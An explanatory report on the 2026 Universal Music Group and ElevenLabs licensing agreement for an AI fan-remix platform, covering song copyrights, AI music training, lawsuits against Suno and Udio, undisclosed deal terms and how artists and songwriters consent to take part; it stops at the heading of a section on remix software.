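# The Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs agreement on a licensed AI music platform

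## The two companies and the rights in a song

On 10 September 2026, Universal Music Group, the world's largest music company, and ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice and audio software, announced a multi-year agreement on licensing and product development. It begins with a platform where fans will remix, mash up and reinterpret tracks by artists who have agreed to have their music used there. The companies' joint statement, *Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs Announce Multi-Year Strategic Agreement* (Hinkle, 2026), said the platform was still in development. The agreement was ElevenLabs' first with a major label (Universal, Sony or Warner, the three largest record companies).

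ElevenLabs provides the software and Universal the catalogue. Universal can license many of the rights a remix needs, but not always all of them, because several people can hold rights in the same song.

### Universal Music Group

Universal runs its operations from Santa Monica, California, and has its corporate seat in Hilversum, the Netherlands. Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) lists Taylor Swift, Billie Eilish and Elton John among Universal's artists. Sir Lucian Grainge is the company's chairman and chief executive.

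Universal Music Group's recorded-music business releases and markets performers' recordings, and it usually owns or controls the copyright in them. Its publishing business represents songwriters and licenses their songs to whoever wants to record, broadcast or stream them. Universal Music Group (2026) reported revenue of €12.5 billion for 2025. Recorded music brought in about €9.5 billion of that and publishing about €2.3 billion, and merchandise made up most of the rest. Subscriptions and streaming made up two thirds of recorded-music revenue. Artist costs, mostly royalties, equaled 46.7% of total revenue.

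Universal attributed part of the growth in its licensing income in the last quarter of 2025 to a "compensatory payment" under a licensing agreement with an AI music platform that it did not name. The company has kept growing since, according to dpa-AFX's *Universal Music Group Q3 Revenue Rises 12.3%; Adjusted EBITDA Grows 9%* (2026), which covers the third quarter of 2026.

### ElevenLabs

Mati Staniszewski, now chief executive, and Piotr Dąbkowski, the chief technology officer, founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. Its first model turned text into speech, and the company is still best known for realistic synthetic voices, which customers use in audiobooks, games and automated phone agents.

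ElevenLabs' valuation has risen very quickly. Investors valued the company at $9 million in its first funding round, according to ElevenLabs (2026), and at $11 billion in February 2026, when it raised $500 million. In September, investors bought $300 million of shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $22 billion, though such a sale doesn't raise money for the company itself. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by late November ElevenLabs was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation.

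Revenue has grown too, though from a much lower base. ElevenLabs's annual recurring revenue, which is roughly what its current contracts would bring in over a year, was $350 million at the end of 2025 and had passed $500 million by May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs's $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno's*. Bloomberg's source put it at $700 million in November. Universal's revenue for 2025 was still more than fifteen times as large.

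Little of this growth comes from songs. ElevenLabs earns 55% of its revenue from large organisations, and it credits much of its recent expansion to voice agents, which handle more than 15 million conversations a week with customers through calls and messages. In August 2025 the company launched ElevenMusic, an app that generates and edits original songs, and it also sells other businesses access to its music models. It had licences from the start with Merlin, which negotiates on behalf of independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, and later made a deal with the distributor Believe. In April 2026 ElevenLabs said that more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists were using ElevenMusic. But it lacked a major label's catalogue, with the famous recordings that fans would most want to rework. Even with that catalogue, a fan platform would have to become very large before it made a noticeable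 difference to either company's accounts.

### Who holds what in a song

Much of the argument over AI music has taken place under US copyright law, which treats a song and a recording of it as two separate works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Sound Recordings* illustrates this with "Rolling in the Deep". Adele and Paul Epworth wrote the song, and Aretha Franklin recorded a version of it.

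The composition is the melody and the words. Adele and Epworth are its authors no matter who sings it, and songwriters normally license their work through publishers. Franklin's version is a sound recording, which captures a particular performance. A recording's authors are the featured performer and the producer who captured and processed the sounds, unless they made it as employees, in which case their employer counts as the author. A label usually ends up owning or controlling the recording through its contracts. Adele's own recording of the song is a separate work with its own owner. Using Franklin's performance therefore requires approaching a different recording owner than using Adele's, but the same two songwriters.

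The two copyrights also differ in how much their owners can forbid. Once a recording of a composition has been released in the United States, anyone may record a cover version under a compulsory licence. They must pay the composition's owner, who cannot refuse. The performer may adapt the arrangement to their own style but may not change the basic melody or fundamental character of the song. The licence does not permit copying an existing recording. Copyright in a recording protects its particular series of sounds against unauthorised copying and revision, so anyone who wants to reuse those sounds generally needs the owner's consent.

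A remix involves both copyrights. If a fan speeds up Franklin's "Rolling in the Deep" and puts a new drum part under her vocal, the fan has copied and altered the recording, which requires permission from whoever controls it, usually a label. The fan has also copied the melody and words, and may have changed the song beyond what a cover allows, which requires permission from whoever controls Adele's and Epworth's rights in the song. If the fan makes a mashup with a second song that also has two writers with a publisher each, the track draws on two recordings and four publishers' shares. The Copyright Office classes such a mashup as a derivative recording, one that incorporates earlier sounds and adds something new. The new material may have its own copyright, but the fan still needs consent to use the earlier recordings and songs.

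Universal can grant all the rights the fan needs when its label controls the recording and its publishing arm represents every writer of the song. Often it cannot, because artists signed to its labels record songs by writers with other publishers, and its songwriters write for artists on rival labels.

Neither copyright covers the sound of Aretha Franklin's voice. Someone could use a convincing synthetic copy of it to make a recording of a song she never sang, without reusing any of her own recordings. Performers who object to that have to rely on publicity, privacy and, in some places, biometric data laws, which vary by jurisdiction. Those rights start with the person, or with the estate where the law extends them past death, and do not pass to a label merely because it owns the recordings. This matters for the new platform because the companies have promised "personalized vocal experiences"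 alongside remixes and mashups.

ElevenLabs has licensed voices with consent, but others have accused it of taking voices without asking. In November 2025 the actor Michael Caine joined its marketplace, where companies ask for approval to use the voices of well-known people. Matthew McConaughey, an investor in the company, uses its software to issue a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice. As Music Business Worldwide recounts, two voice actors, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, alleged that ElevenLabs had cloned their voices to make default voices for its service, and the company settled with them in November 2025. A group of journalists and voice workers filed a class action in Illinois in May 2026, alleging that the company had extracted voiceprints from recordings without notice or consent. That case was still open in September.

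Musicians have begun to bring similar claims. The songwriter Jason Isbell and several others filed a proposed class action against Suno, which makes song-generating software. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes the suit as concerning the musicians' identifying attributes. Even if a label had licensed every recording and composition to Suno, that would not resolve the complaint.

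### Training on a song and using it as an input

A generative music model is a program that produces new audio, usually from a written request such as "slow country ballad with a female singer". In its August 2024 answer to the record companies' lawsuit, Suno described its model as a neural network built by showing the program tens of millions of recordings.

In outline, developers train a song generator by converting each recording into a long series of numbers and pairing it with a text description. They hide part of the recording, or cover it with noise, and have the program estimate what belongs there. The program compares its estimate with the real sound and shifts its internal numbers slightly so that the next estimate is closer. It repeats this correction a vast number of times. By the end, the internal numbers reflect regularities across the collection, such as which chords tend to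 follow which, how a snare drum decays, and what usually happens when a chorus arrives. In a court filing, Udio (2024), which runs another song generator, called the result "a staggeringly complex collection of statistical insights".

The finished model does not store songs as files. Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, relied on that fact when he said the technology was designed to produce new outputs and not to "memorize and regurgitate" existing ones (AP, *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*, 2024). However, generative models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data even when they are designed not to.

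A song can also enter the process after training, when a user supplies it. In reference generation, the software makes new audio from an existing track, whether or not that track was in the training data. Suno already offered something similar in 2024. Rolling Stone India described an option for users to upload a sound file and have the model expand on it.

Training a model on "Rolling in the Deep" affects the song's owner differently from letting fans use it as an input. In training, the recording is one of perhaps tens of millions, and it slightly changes the model's parameters before any fan opens the app. Nobody can easily tell afterwards what it contributed to a given output, and removing its influence may require training the model again. When the recording is an input, a fan has chosen it, so the service can identify the track, count how often fans pick it, and stop offering it the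 next day if the artist withdraws. A label can license either use without the other. For example, an artist might allow remixes of a single but refuse to let a whole catalogue be used to train a model that will later write songs for strangers.

### Why permission became the dispute

The large AI music companies trained their models without first asking permission. On 24 June 2024, record companies including Universal, Sony and Warner labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Uncharted Labs, the developer of Udio, in New York. The RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, argued in *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024) that the two developers had copied decades of popular recordings without consent or payment, and that the resulting music would compete with the originals and devalue them. The plaintiffs, who sued as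 owners of recordings, asked for damages and for orders barring further infringement. The music publishers' association, whose members control compositions, supported them without joining the suits. So did the American Federation of Musicians, which wanted consent, credit and pay for the use of its members' sound.

Suno's answer left few facts in dispute. 404 Media's *AI music generator Suno admits it was trained on essentially all music* quotes the filing's description of the training data, which included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. The company conceded that many Universal recordings were probably among them. It relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises a later version of the defence, in which Suno maintained that any copying took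 place in a back-end process the public never sees and served to make a new product. The remaining question was whether that copying needed permission. The labels had good reason to fight over training in particular, since US copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a fresh imitation of its sound. If the finished songs merely resemble the originals, the copying done for training may be a label's best claim.

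PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) shows that the court had still not decided the fair-use question when Suno filed a further motion on 30 October 2026. By then, Universal had settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner with Suno a month later, and both settlements came with licences. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, sees such deals as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the 2024 cases, and a ruling in Suno's favour would probably be of limited use to the service it now plans. This is because Suno's argument concerns copying that no listener hears, while a fan remix plays recognisable parts of a recording to other people, which is much harder to defend without a licence.

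## What the agreement says and what it leaves undisclosed

ElevenLabs now has a licence for music from Universal, but neither company has published the contract. Outsiders know about it from a joint statement of a few hundred words, which Hinkle posted for Universal on 10 September 2026 and ElevenLabs posted on its own site with slightly different wording. In the statement, the companies only outline the contract, which presumably sets out each side's obligations. They also mix what they have signed with what they hope to make.

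### What the companies agreed to do

The multi-year licence is the most definite part of the agreement. Music Week's *UMG and ElevenLabs to launch AI-powered music platform* notes that it followed a year of reports about licensing talks.

Fans will get only the part of Universal's catalogue whose artists and songwriters opt in, and the companies named none, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal*. Universal has a similar arrangement with Spotify, which is building its own tool for AI covers and remixes. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that artists will decide whether to join that tool, even where their label has already licensed its catalogue. If the ElevenLabs licence works the same way, Universal's agreement alone won't make a song available, and the platform could open with anything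 from a handful of songs to many thousands.

ElevenLabs will launch the fan platform, the only product the companies described in any detail. Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, said Universal would contribute its "global community and rights management expertise" and ElevenLabs its models and products. This suggests that ElevenLabs will run the service while Universal works out whose permission each song needs and who should be paid. That would be a lot of work for a mashup of two songs with four publishers in total. The companies did not explain who would deal with a songwriter whose share the service had overlooked.

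Fans will be able to make remixes, mashups, "new track interpretations" and "personalized vocal experiences". An interpretation could be a folk song reworked as a dance track, which Music Business Worldwide lists among the Financial Times' examples of what Spotify's tool will do. The companies have not said what a personalised vocal is, and it could be anything from a singer greeting a fan by name to the fan's own voice replacing the singer's. They introduced the list with the word "including", so these are examples of what they plan. ElevenLabs could launch with only remixes and mashups and add voices much later without contradicting the announcement.

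The companies will also jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters. A tool that extracts a clean vocal from an old live tape would fit this description, as would one that drafts a backing track for a songwriter's demo, but the companies themselves gave no examples or dates. They also did not specify whether artists signed to other labels could use the products.

Finally, the agreement includes developing further products and fan experiences "in the months and years to come". The contract probably provides for later projects in some form, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether either had failed to meet its obligations. If they had released nothing beyond the fan platform by 2030, one of them might have broken a contractual duty, or both might have lost interest.

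### The principles and the chief executives' statements

The companies say the agreement reflects their shared commitment to three principles: AI music companies should build their products responsibly, they should respect human artistry, and songwriters and performers should receive part of the resulting value.

The first two principles set no test that a product could clearly fail. Universal would presumably consider training on recordings without permission irresponsible, given what the labels have argued in court since 2024, but the companies did not write that down. They could have promised, for instance, to train only on licensed recordings, or to remove a song within a week of an artist's request. Respect for artistry is even vaguer, because one singer might find any synthetic version of their voice disrespectful while another enjoys hearing what fans do with it.

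The principle about sharing value is more specific, because it means that songwriters as well as performers should get something. It doesn't set an amount, so a service that paid each artist ten dollars a year would still be sharing value with them.

Staniszewski went further and said artists and songwriters would be "fairly compensated". Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs on a new AI-powered creation* keeps the phrase in quotation marks, which seems right while neither company has published a rate or a formula. Sir Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, was more careful about money. He said responsible AI could inspire discovery, bring artists and fans closer and unlock "new revenue opportunities" for the creative community, but none of this is a promise about what Universal will pay.

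Artists may still get some use from the public principles by quoting them in negotiations. ElevenLabs' need for their consent probably protects them better than the wording does, because others could decline to take part if the first participants found the payments poor or the remixes embarrassing.

### Why the platform is separate from ElevenLabs' other products

The companies said that the new platform would be distinct from both ElevenMusic and the Music API, which lets other businesses build ElevenLabs' music models into their own software. The reason for a separate platform isn't immediately clear, because ElevenMusic already offers remixing. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* describes ElevenMusic as a single service for listening, remixing and creating original music that runs on a licensed model.

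The companies gave no reason for keeping the platform separate from ElevenLabs' existing music products. One likely reason is that those products depend on licences from other rights holders. Merlin and Kobalt signed agreements with ElevenLabs for them, and Music Business Worldwide reported a training deal with SourceAudio that gave ElevenLabs access to millions of pre-cleared songs. If ElevenLabs put Universal's songs into the same app, it would have to reconcile several sets of terms or track which terms applied to each song a user made.

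Universal may also want more control over what happens to finished tracks. ElevenMusic users have rights to what they make, and Mulliner (2026) announced lossless downloads for free and paying users in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*. Businesses that use the Music API may want music for an advertisement or a game, but a label that lets fans rework a hit is unlikely to want the result used in an advertisement without the artist's knowledge.

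ElevenLabs could handle some of this with rules inside one app, as it already does in ElevenMusic by blocking downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs. So the companies probably did not need a separate platform for technical reasons. But a separate platform makes it easier to tell artists exactly what they are agreeing to and to count the revenue their music brings in.

The Next Web argues that ElevenLabs can offer developers something its rivals cannot because it has a licensed product alongside its others. That seems premature, since developers use the Music API and the companies have announced nothing that would make Universal's music available through it.

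Separate products can still share a model. On 11 September, the day after the Universal announcement, ElevenLabs released Music v2.5, the new default model in ElevenMusic. Mulliner noted at the end of the post that the Universal agreement "is separate from Music v2.5". Without that note, readers could easily have assumed that the new model was trained on Universal's recordings.

Suno faced the same question that week, when it released its v6 models on 9 September. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that the models' training data did not include recordings from Universal or Sony. His answer was more specific than ElevenLabs' note, which separates the agreement from one model but does not describe the recordings used to train that model. ElevenLabs could still train a later version, or a model for the fan platform alone, on Universal's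 music if the licence allows it.

### What the companies did not disclose

The companies did not disclose the agreement's fees, its length, the countries it covers, or whether it includes an equity stake or exclusivity. They did not say whether ElevenLabs may train on Universal's music or how far the licence extends to compositions. They also gave no name, price or launch date for the platform.

Training is probably the most important of these for artists, since a developer cannot easily remove a song's influence from a finished model. Universal was explicit about training when it settled with Udio in October 2025, and Bloomberg reported that Udio's new service would use AI technology trained on licensed music from Universal's artists. Universal and ElevenLabs used the looser phrase "built on licensed music", which could mean that a model will learn from Universal's recordings, or only that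 fans will start from tracks that Universal has licensed. Staniszewski's reference to "our AI models" fits either reading, since ElevenLabs could use Universal's tracks as inputs to its existing models or train new ones on them.

The difference from the Udio announcement is weak evidence that the ElevenLabs licence does not cover training. Universal has announced training rights before, but it had sued Udio over training, so it had a particular reason to tell artists that the new model would have permission.

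It is also unclear whether the licence covers compositions as well as recordings. The companies referred several times to songwriters as well as artists, so they evidently expect to use compositions with the writers' agreement. But they did not say that Universal's publishing business had granted a licence. Universal's agreement with Spotify, announced on 21 May 2026, covered both recorded music and publishing, according to Music Business Worldwide. If the ElevenLabs licence covers only recordings, ElevenLabs will need separate permission for the composition behind every track, including those Universal publishes. If it covers publishing too, ElevenLabs will still need further permission for songs with co-writers whom Universal does not publish. A song could then be missing from the platform even though its singer had opted in, because one co-writer's publisher had not agreed.

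The fee structure would show whether Universal or ElevenLabs carries the risk that few people use the platform. Under a fixed fee, ElevenLabs would pay Universal the same amount regardless of use. Under a revenue share, Universal would earn less if the platform was unpopular. Licences often combine the two, with a guaranteed minimum and a share above it. The Next Web complains more broadly that everything that will decide whether the deal matters is missing, including how many artists agree and what they earn.

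Neither company has mentioned Universal taking an equity stake in ElevenLabs, but one would not be unusual, since Universal recently joined Sony and Warner in investing in the AI company Stability AI. With a stake, Universal could profit even if the platform failed. ElevenLabs' valuation rose from $3.3 billion in January 2025, as Music Business Worldwide reported, to $11 billion in February 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, an investor who held 1% throughout would have gained about $77 million on paper. A stake would matter to artists as well as shareholders, because artists would not automatically receive any of Universal's gain.

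"Multi-year" could mean two years or ten. For comparison, Kobalt's licence for ElevenLabs' existing music model lasts two years. The length affects how much ElevenLabs can sensibly spend on building the platform. When the licence ends, ElevenLabs might have to delete fans' remixes, keep them but stop anyone making new ones, or retire a model trained on Universal's recordings. The companies have not said whether their contract covers this.

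Universal has clearly not promised to work only with ElevenLabs. Grainge described ElevenLabs as part of a "growing ecosystem of partners", and Universal has already licensed fan remixing to Spotify. The agreement could still include narrower exclusivity terms, such as Universal reserving one kind of vocal product for ElevenLabs, or ElevenLabs agreeing not to sign with Sony or Warner for a time. Either would limit what artists and fans could do elsewhere.

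It is also unclear which countries the agreement covers. Music Business Worldwide called it "global" in its headline, but the companies named no countries, and Staniszewski's phrase "global community" describes the people Universal reaches. Even with a worldwide licence, ElevenLabs might start where permissions are simplest or offer fewer vocal features in some places, because copyright rules and the laws protecting a performer's voice differ between countries.

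The price will affect how many fans use the platform and how much revenue there is to divide. Udio announced a subscription service, and the Financial Times' sources say Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of its ordinary subscription. ElevenLabs could also offer a free tier or charge per track, and it has not ruled out either.

### The platform's status in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have opened the platform, named it or announced a participating artist. Some early headlines suggested otherwise. The headline of Angelo's 11 September article, for example, used the word "launch", though the companies had announced only that they were developing a music platform. Engadget noted at the time that the software seemed to have no name and the companies had given no release date.

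There has been little news since. ElevenLabs' version of Hinkle's text also describes the platform as "now in development" and adds no terms. Universal Music Group (2026) led its third-quarter results, published on 29 October, with faster subscription growth, wider margins and the contribution of Downtown, which has extended its services for artists and labels.

*Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that Grainge discussed AI with investors after those results. He complained that streaming platforms now receive more than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 at the start of 2025, and that on some services AI acts account for up to five of the top ten blues albums without being clearly labelled. He used this to argue for licensed innovation, transparency and fair economic terms, and said he was not arguing against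 AI. The planned platform fits that argument, but his remarks are not evidence that it is closer to opening.

Spotify's tool gives a rough idea of how long such a product can take. Universal and Spotify announced their agreement in May 2026, and the Financial Times' sources expect a launch in the first quarter of 2027, about seven to ten months later, though they cautioned that the timing was not final. The same interval would put the launch of ElevenLabs' platform between April and July 2027. ElevenLabs could move faster because it already runs an app with remixing, or slower if it has trouble recruiting artists. It will be asking many of the same artists as Spotify, and one of the Financial Times' sources said that today's major stars had been harder to sign up for Spotify's tool than some veteran acts, according to Music Business Worldwide.

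## How artists and songwriters agree to take part

Universal and ElevenLabs have promised fans music from "participating artists and songwriters", but the announcement on ElevenLabs' site does not explain how anyone joins. A singer might approve songs one at a time, or a manager might agree with the label to include a whole catalogue. It is also unclear what participants would be agreeing to, because the planned features could require several kinds of consent.

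### What participation could include

ElevenLabs could need an artist's agreement for up to four uses: training a model on a recording, letting fans alter it, letting them combine it with somebody else's song, and imitating the artist's voice. A licence normally covers only the uses it names, and an artist could have good reasons to accept some and refuse others. A guitarist might let a model train on her albums because listeners probably wouldn't recognise them in what it produces, but not want fans to alter her best-known single.

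Alterations range from speeding a song up for a workout playlist to giving it new words. An artist who is happy with the first may hate the second, particularly if the song is about a bereavement or a political cause. If asked only a single yes-or-no question about remixes, that artist would have to either refuse harmless changes or accept offensive ones.

Consent to mashups has to be more open-ended, because an artist can't know in advance which song a fan will combine with theirs. A platform with only 1,000 songs would have 499,500 possible pairs, so ElevenLabs could not realistically ask about each one. Artists would have to agree beforehand to have their songs combined with others they had not heard, perhaps with exceptions for particular acts or kinds of song.

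Voice imitation probably needs the most specific consent, since fans could make a singer appear to perform words the singer never sang.

### Who may have to agree

The label usually controls the recording, so ElevenLabs needs the label's licence to train on it or let fans rework it. Whether the label must also ask the artist depends on their contract. One artist may have negotiated a veto over remixes while another left such decisions to the label, and a contract from the 1980s is unlikely to mention AI training. Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) points out that labels can't assume they may license an imitation of a performer's voice without asking the performer.

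Songwriters may have a stronger say over remixes than performers do. Complete Music Update notes that under most publishing contracts, the publisher needs the songwriter's approval before allowing an adaptation that clearly reworks a song. A single co-writer might therefore be able to keep a song off the platform. In the United States, one co-writer can generally grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent if they share the proceeds with them. But publishers usually license only their own shares, so a cautious service will want a licence for every share.

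Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) warns that artists who use samples, licensed beats or outside collaborators may lack the authority to approve AI training by themselves. The same problem could arise with remixes, since a producer who cleared a drum break for one record in 1995 probably did not get permission for thousands of fans to rework it. If a performer or writer has died, the estate may have to decide, and the heirs may disagree.

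Suppose a fan makes a mashup of two songs. Each song has one recording owner, one featured artist and three songwriters split between two publishers. Seven parties might therefore have to give permission for each song, or fourteen for the mashup, assuming nobody is involved in both songs and neither recording contains a sample. If all fourteen decided separately about training, alteration and combination, and the two featured artists also decided about their voices, there would be 44 decisions.

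Existing contracts and blanket licences, which cover everything a company controls, can greatly reduce the number of permissions needed. Suppose Universal owns both recordings and publishes some of the writers on each song, while Kobalt publishes the rest. If Universal's licence covers publishing as well as recordings, one agreement with Universal and another with Kobalt would replace six company permissions. Under an opt-in rule, ElevenLabs would still need consent from the two singers and possibly from the six songwriters.

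| Whose permission | Asking everyone separately | Blanket licences, writers still asked | Blanket licences, publishers decide for writers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recording owners and publishers | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Featured artists | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Songwriters | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The number of conversations may be even lower. If each singer co-wrote their own song, the ten approvals in the middle column would come from eight people and companies. ElevenLabs could also reuse each approval, so it would not need to ask again if a second fan picked the same two songs. The count depends most on the songwriters, whose contracts are private.

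ElevenLabs has avoided this problem before by leaving out songs with divided rights. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reports what Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told clients when ElevenLabs licensed music for its own song generator in August 2025. A song could qualify only if Kobalt controlled all of the composition's mechanical rights, which are the rights to reproduce it in recordings, and Merlin had cleared the recording. Neither song in the example would have qualified, because each has two publishers. The same rule would exclude many hits from a platform meant for famous songs, since hits often have several writers.

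### What Universal has promised

Universal made its most specific commitment on consent eleven months before the ElevenLabs agreement. On 13 October 2025, Sir Lucian Grainge wrote to staff that, without the artist's consent, the company would "NOT license any model that uses an artist's voice" or generates new songs incorporating an artist's existing songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy* reproduces the full memo.

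This policy would apply to most of what ElevenLabs plans. A mashup incorporates existing songs, and a personalised vocal may well use an artist's voice. It is less clear whether the policy covers simpler changes, because someone could argue that a slowed-down track is not a new song. Grainge wrote only of artists, without mentioning estates or songwriters who don't perform. Universal has since included songwriters among the participants in the ElevenLabs platform.

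Grainge did not promise to ask each artist about training. He wrote that Universal would consider only products whose models were "trained responsibly", which could mean that Universal had licensed the training on its artists' behalf. Complete Music Update inferred that Universal would not seek individual consent for uses other than the two he named. It argued that he was mainly confirming that Universal would ask for consent where his lawyers were certain it was required. That seems right for voices, but the promise may also give a say over remixes to performers whose contracts include no veto.

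Grainge took a similar position in May 2026, after Universal licensed Spotify's planned remix tool. At an event in Los Angeles, he said of that deal, "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in" (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line*). Again, he did not mention training. When Universal settled with Udio the previous autumn, Complete Music Update reported that the major labels had so far resisted calls for explicit consent when they license music for general model training.

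An artist who stays off the fan platform can't be sure from Universal's public statements that ElevenLabs will never train on their recordings. Universal may not have licensed training, or it may have made training opt-in too. But "participating artists" could also mean only those whose songs fans can select, while ElevenLabs trains on a larger group of recordings.

### Opt-in at Udio and Spotify

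Udio has described more detailed controls than ElevenLabs has. In *A New Era of Music*, a post for Udio's users on the Universal deal, chief executive Andrew Sanchez said artists would "set permissions for what and how you can create". He listed songs in an artist's voice and style, remixes and mashups among the planned features, and gave an email address for artists who wanted to be involved. According to a Billboard report reposted by Radio X, fans would be able to swap in the voices only of Universal artists who had chosen to make their vocals available. A singer could presumably allow remixes and still withhold their voice.

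The same report cited a source close to the deal who said participating artists and songwriters would be rewarded for training as well as for what fans make. This suggests that joining Udio's new service includes agreeing to training, but does not establish that Udio will exclude everyone else's recordings from the training data.

Udio's experience also suggests that artists have some bargaining power. In May 2026, its CEO, Andrew Sanchez, told Music Business Worldwide (*Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*) that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. A new version of Udio would allow this only if the artist had opted in. If few well-known artists agree, Udio will have to refuse many of its users' requests. ElevenLabs will probably have the same difficulty, since fans will come to its platform to rework particular songs.

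Spotify designed its tool for covers and remixes rather than entirely new works, so an artist who joins agrees to a more limited set of uses than Udio plans. Spotify has signed agreements with companies first and left artists to decide afterwards. Its May 2026 agreements with Universal covered recordings and publishing together, but it has also licensed the two separately. In August, Spotify announced an agreement with Merlin that gives artists on member labels the option to take part, and another with Kobalt for "participating songwriters". If Merlin licenses a song's recording and Kobalt licenses its composition, the song could therefore need consent from both the artist and the writers.

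Believe and TuneCore, its distribution service for artists who release their own music, have the clearest procedure. They announced on 20 October 2026 that their artists could join Spotify's AI remix tool. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes two steps. Artists and labels first choose whether they want to hear about AI programmes in general. Those who do will receive information about Spotify's tool and decide separately whether to join it.

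The second step protects people who ticked the first box out of curiosity. It also lets them read about a particular product before agreeing to it, which a general consent to "AI uses" would not allow. However, labels as well as artists can use the procedure, so a small label that distributes through Believe may make the choice for its bands. Universal could adopt the same two steps for ElevenLabs, but it has not announced plans to do so.

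By early December 2026, Udio, Spotify and Universal had not said publicly how many artists had agreed to take part. The best indication of take-up is the Financial Times' report that today's biggest stars were harder to recruit for Spotify's tool than some veteran acts. Even a large count could be misleading, because ten thousand little-known artists might attract fewer fans than ten stars.

### Objections from artists' organisations

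The Music Artists Coalition, an American trade body, raised several objections within days of the Universal and Udio deal. Complete Music Update's *Artists must have creative control in AI deals* (2025) reports that the coalition wants the original creators to have meaningful control over whether and how their work trains AI systems, a broader demand than Grainge's promise. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager on its board, said that in earlier digital deals everyone had talked about partnership while artists ended up "on the sidelines with scraps".

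Labels and artists agree that an AI company needs permission to train on their music, but they disagree about who should give it. In Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026), Michael Nash of Universal defended the 2024 lawsuits partly by saying that nobody had considered the artists' interests or asked for consent. The coalition could make much the same complaint about a label that licensed training without asking its artists.

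Labels have a practical reason to decide centrally, because a developer may want millions of recordings and waiting for an answer on each would be slow. But ElevenLabs' earlier licences show that some choice is possible. Billboard reported that Kobalt's songwriters and Merlin's members could decide whether to let ElevenLabs train on their works. Hubert told Kobalt's clients that this would let them make "a clear and informed decision". Merlin's members are labels and distributors rather than individual performers, so this arrangement did not guarantee every artist a say.

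The coalition also asked what happens when several songwriters or performers on one song disagree. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff* shows that this question also covered training. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect a reluctant co-writer, but it would also let someone with a 5% share deprive the others of income. A majority rule would protect that income but allow the reluctant co-writer to be overruled. I know of no published rule for the ElevenLabs platform, and the contracts may already set different rules for different songs.

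Pressure to join is harder to document. An artist who depends on Universal to promote the next album may hesitate to refuse, even if nobody threatens them, and a famous artist can refuse more easily than a new one. In 2024, Universal withdrew its music from TikTok when licensing talks failed. Billboard's interviewer told Nash that Taylor Swift had found a way to return her songs to the app before an album release, and Nash replied that the music community had largely supported Universal's position. The episode suggests that stars have more freedom to depart from their label's plans, though it isn't evidence that Universal pushes artists into AI products.

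Universal mainly answers worries about control by saying that it chooses services artists would want to join. Nash said Universal had avoided AI companies that let users take tracks elsewhere, partly because asking artists to opt in to them would not have been "a very compelling pitch". A Music Business Worldwide opinion piece, *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, welcomes both the artist opt-in and the limits on sharing.

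Artists also need enough information to make the choice. *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, from the law firm Manatt, advises them to consider creative controls before opting in, and to ask how an audit would work and whether they will learn how often a platform uses their songs. One of Manatt's partners, Jordan Bromley, sits on the coalition's board. Grainge partly addressed this need in his memo, where he wrote that Universal had set up teams to take AI opportunities directly to artists and their representatives. Those teams could explain a complicated product well, but they work for a company that stands to earn money when artists say yes, so an artist would still want independent advice.

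Withdrawal may be the hardest problem to fix once an artist has agreed to take part. The distributor Symphonic, which offers its artists' music to AI developers for training, has unusually clear terms. Participation is voluntary, but according to Hypebot, an artist who joins must include their entire Symphonic account and cannot freely opt in and out while the distribution agreement lasts. Licences that Symphonic has already issued can continue after the artist leaves, and the artist can't simply remove music from a model already trained on it.

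Even a contract that requires retraining can leave an artist's work in the model long after they withdraw. The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist from an artists' rights blog, warns about agreements that require a developer to retrain only, for example, twice a year. If an artist withdrew just after a retraining, their work could remain in the model for almost six months. Sanchez has said that an artist could easily have uses of their replicated voice removed from Udio, but removing finished tracks does not change the model that made them.

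Even if ElevenLabs never trains on Universal's music, it would have to decide what to do with mashups fans had already made if a songwriter withdrew. If one of the six songwriters in the earlier example withdrew, everyone behind the other song in a mashup might still want to keep it.

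## How software can remix, mash up and reinterpret a song

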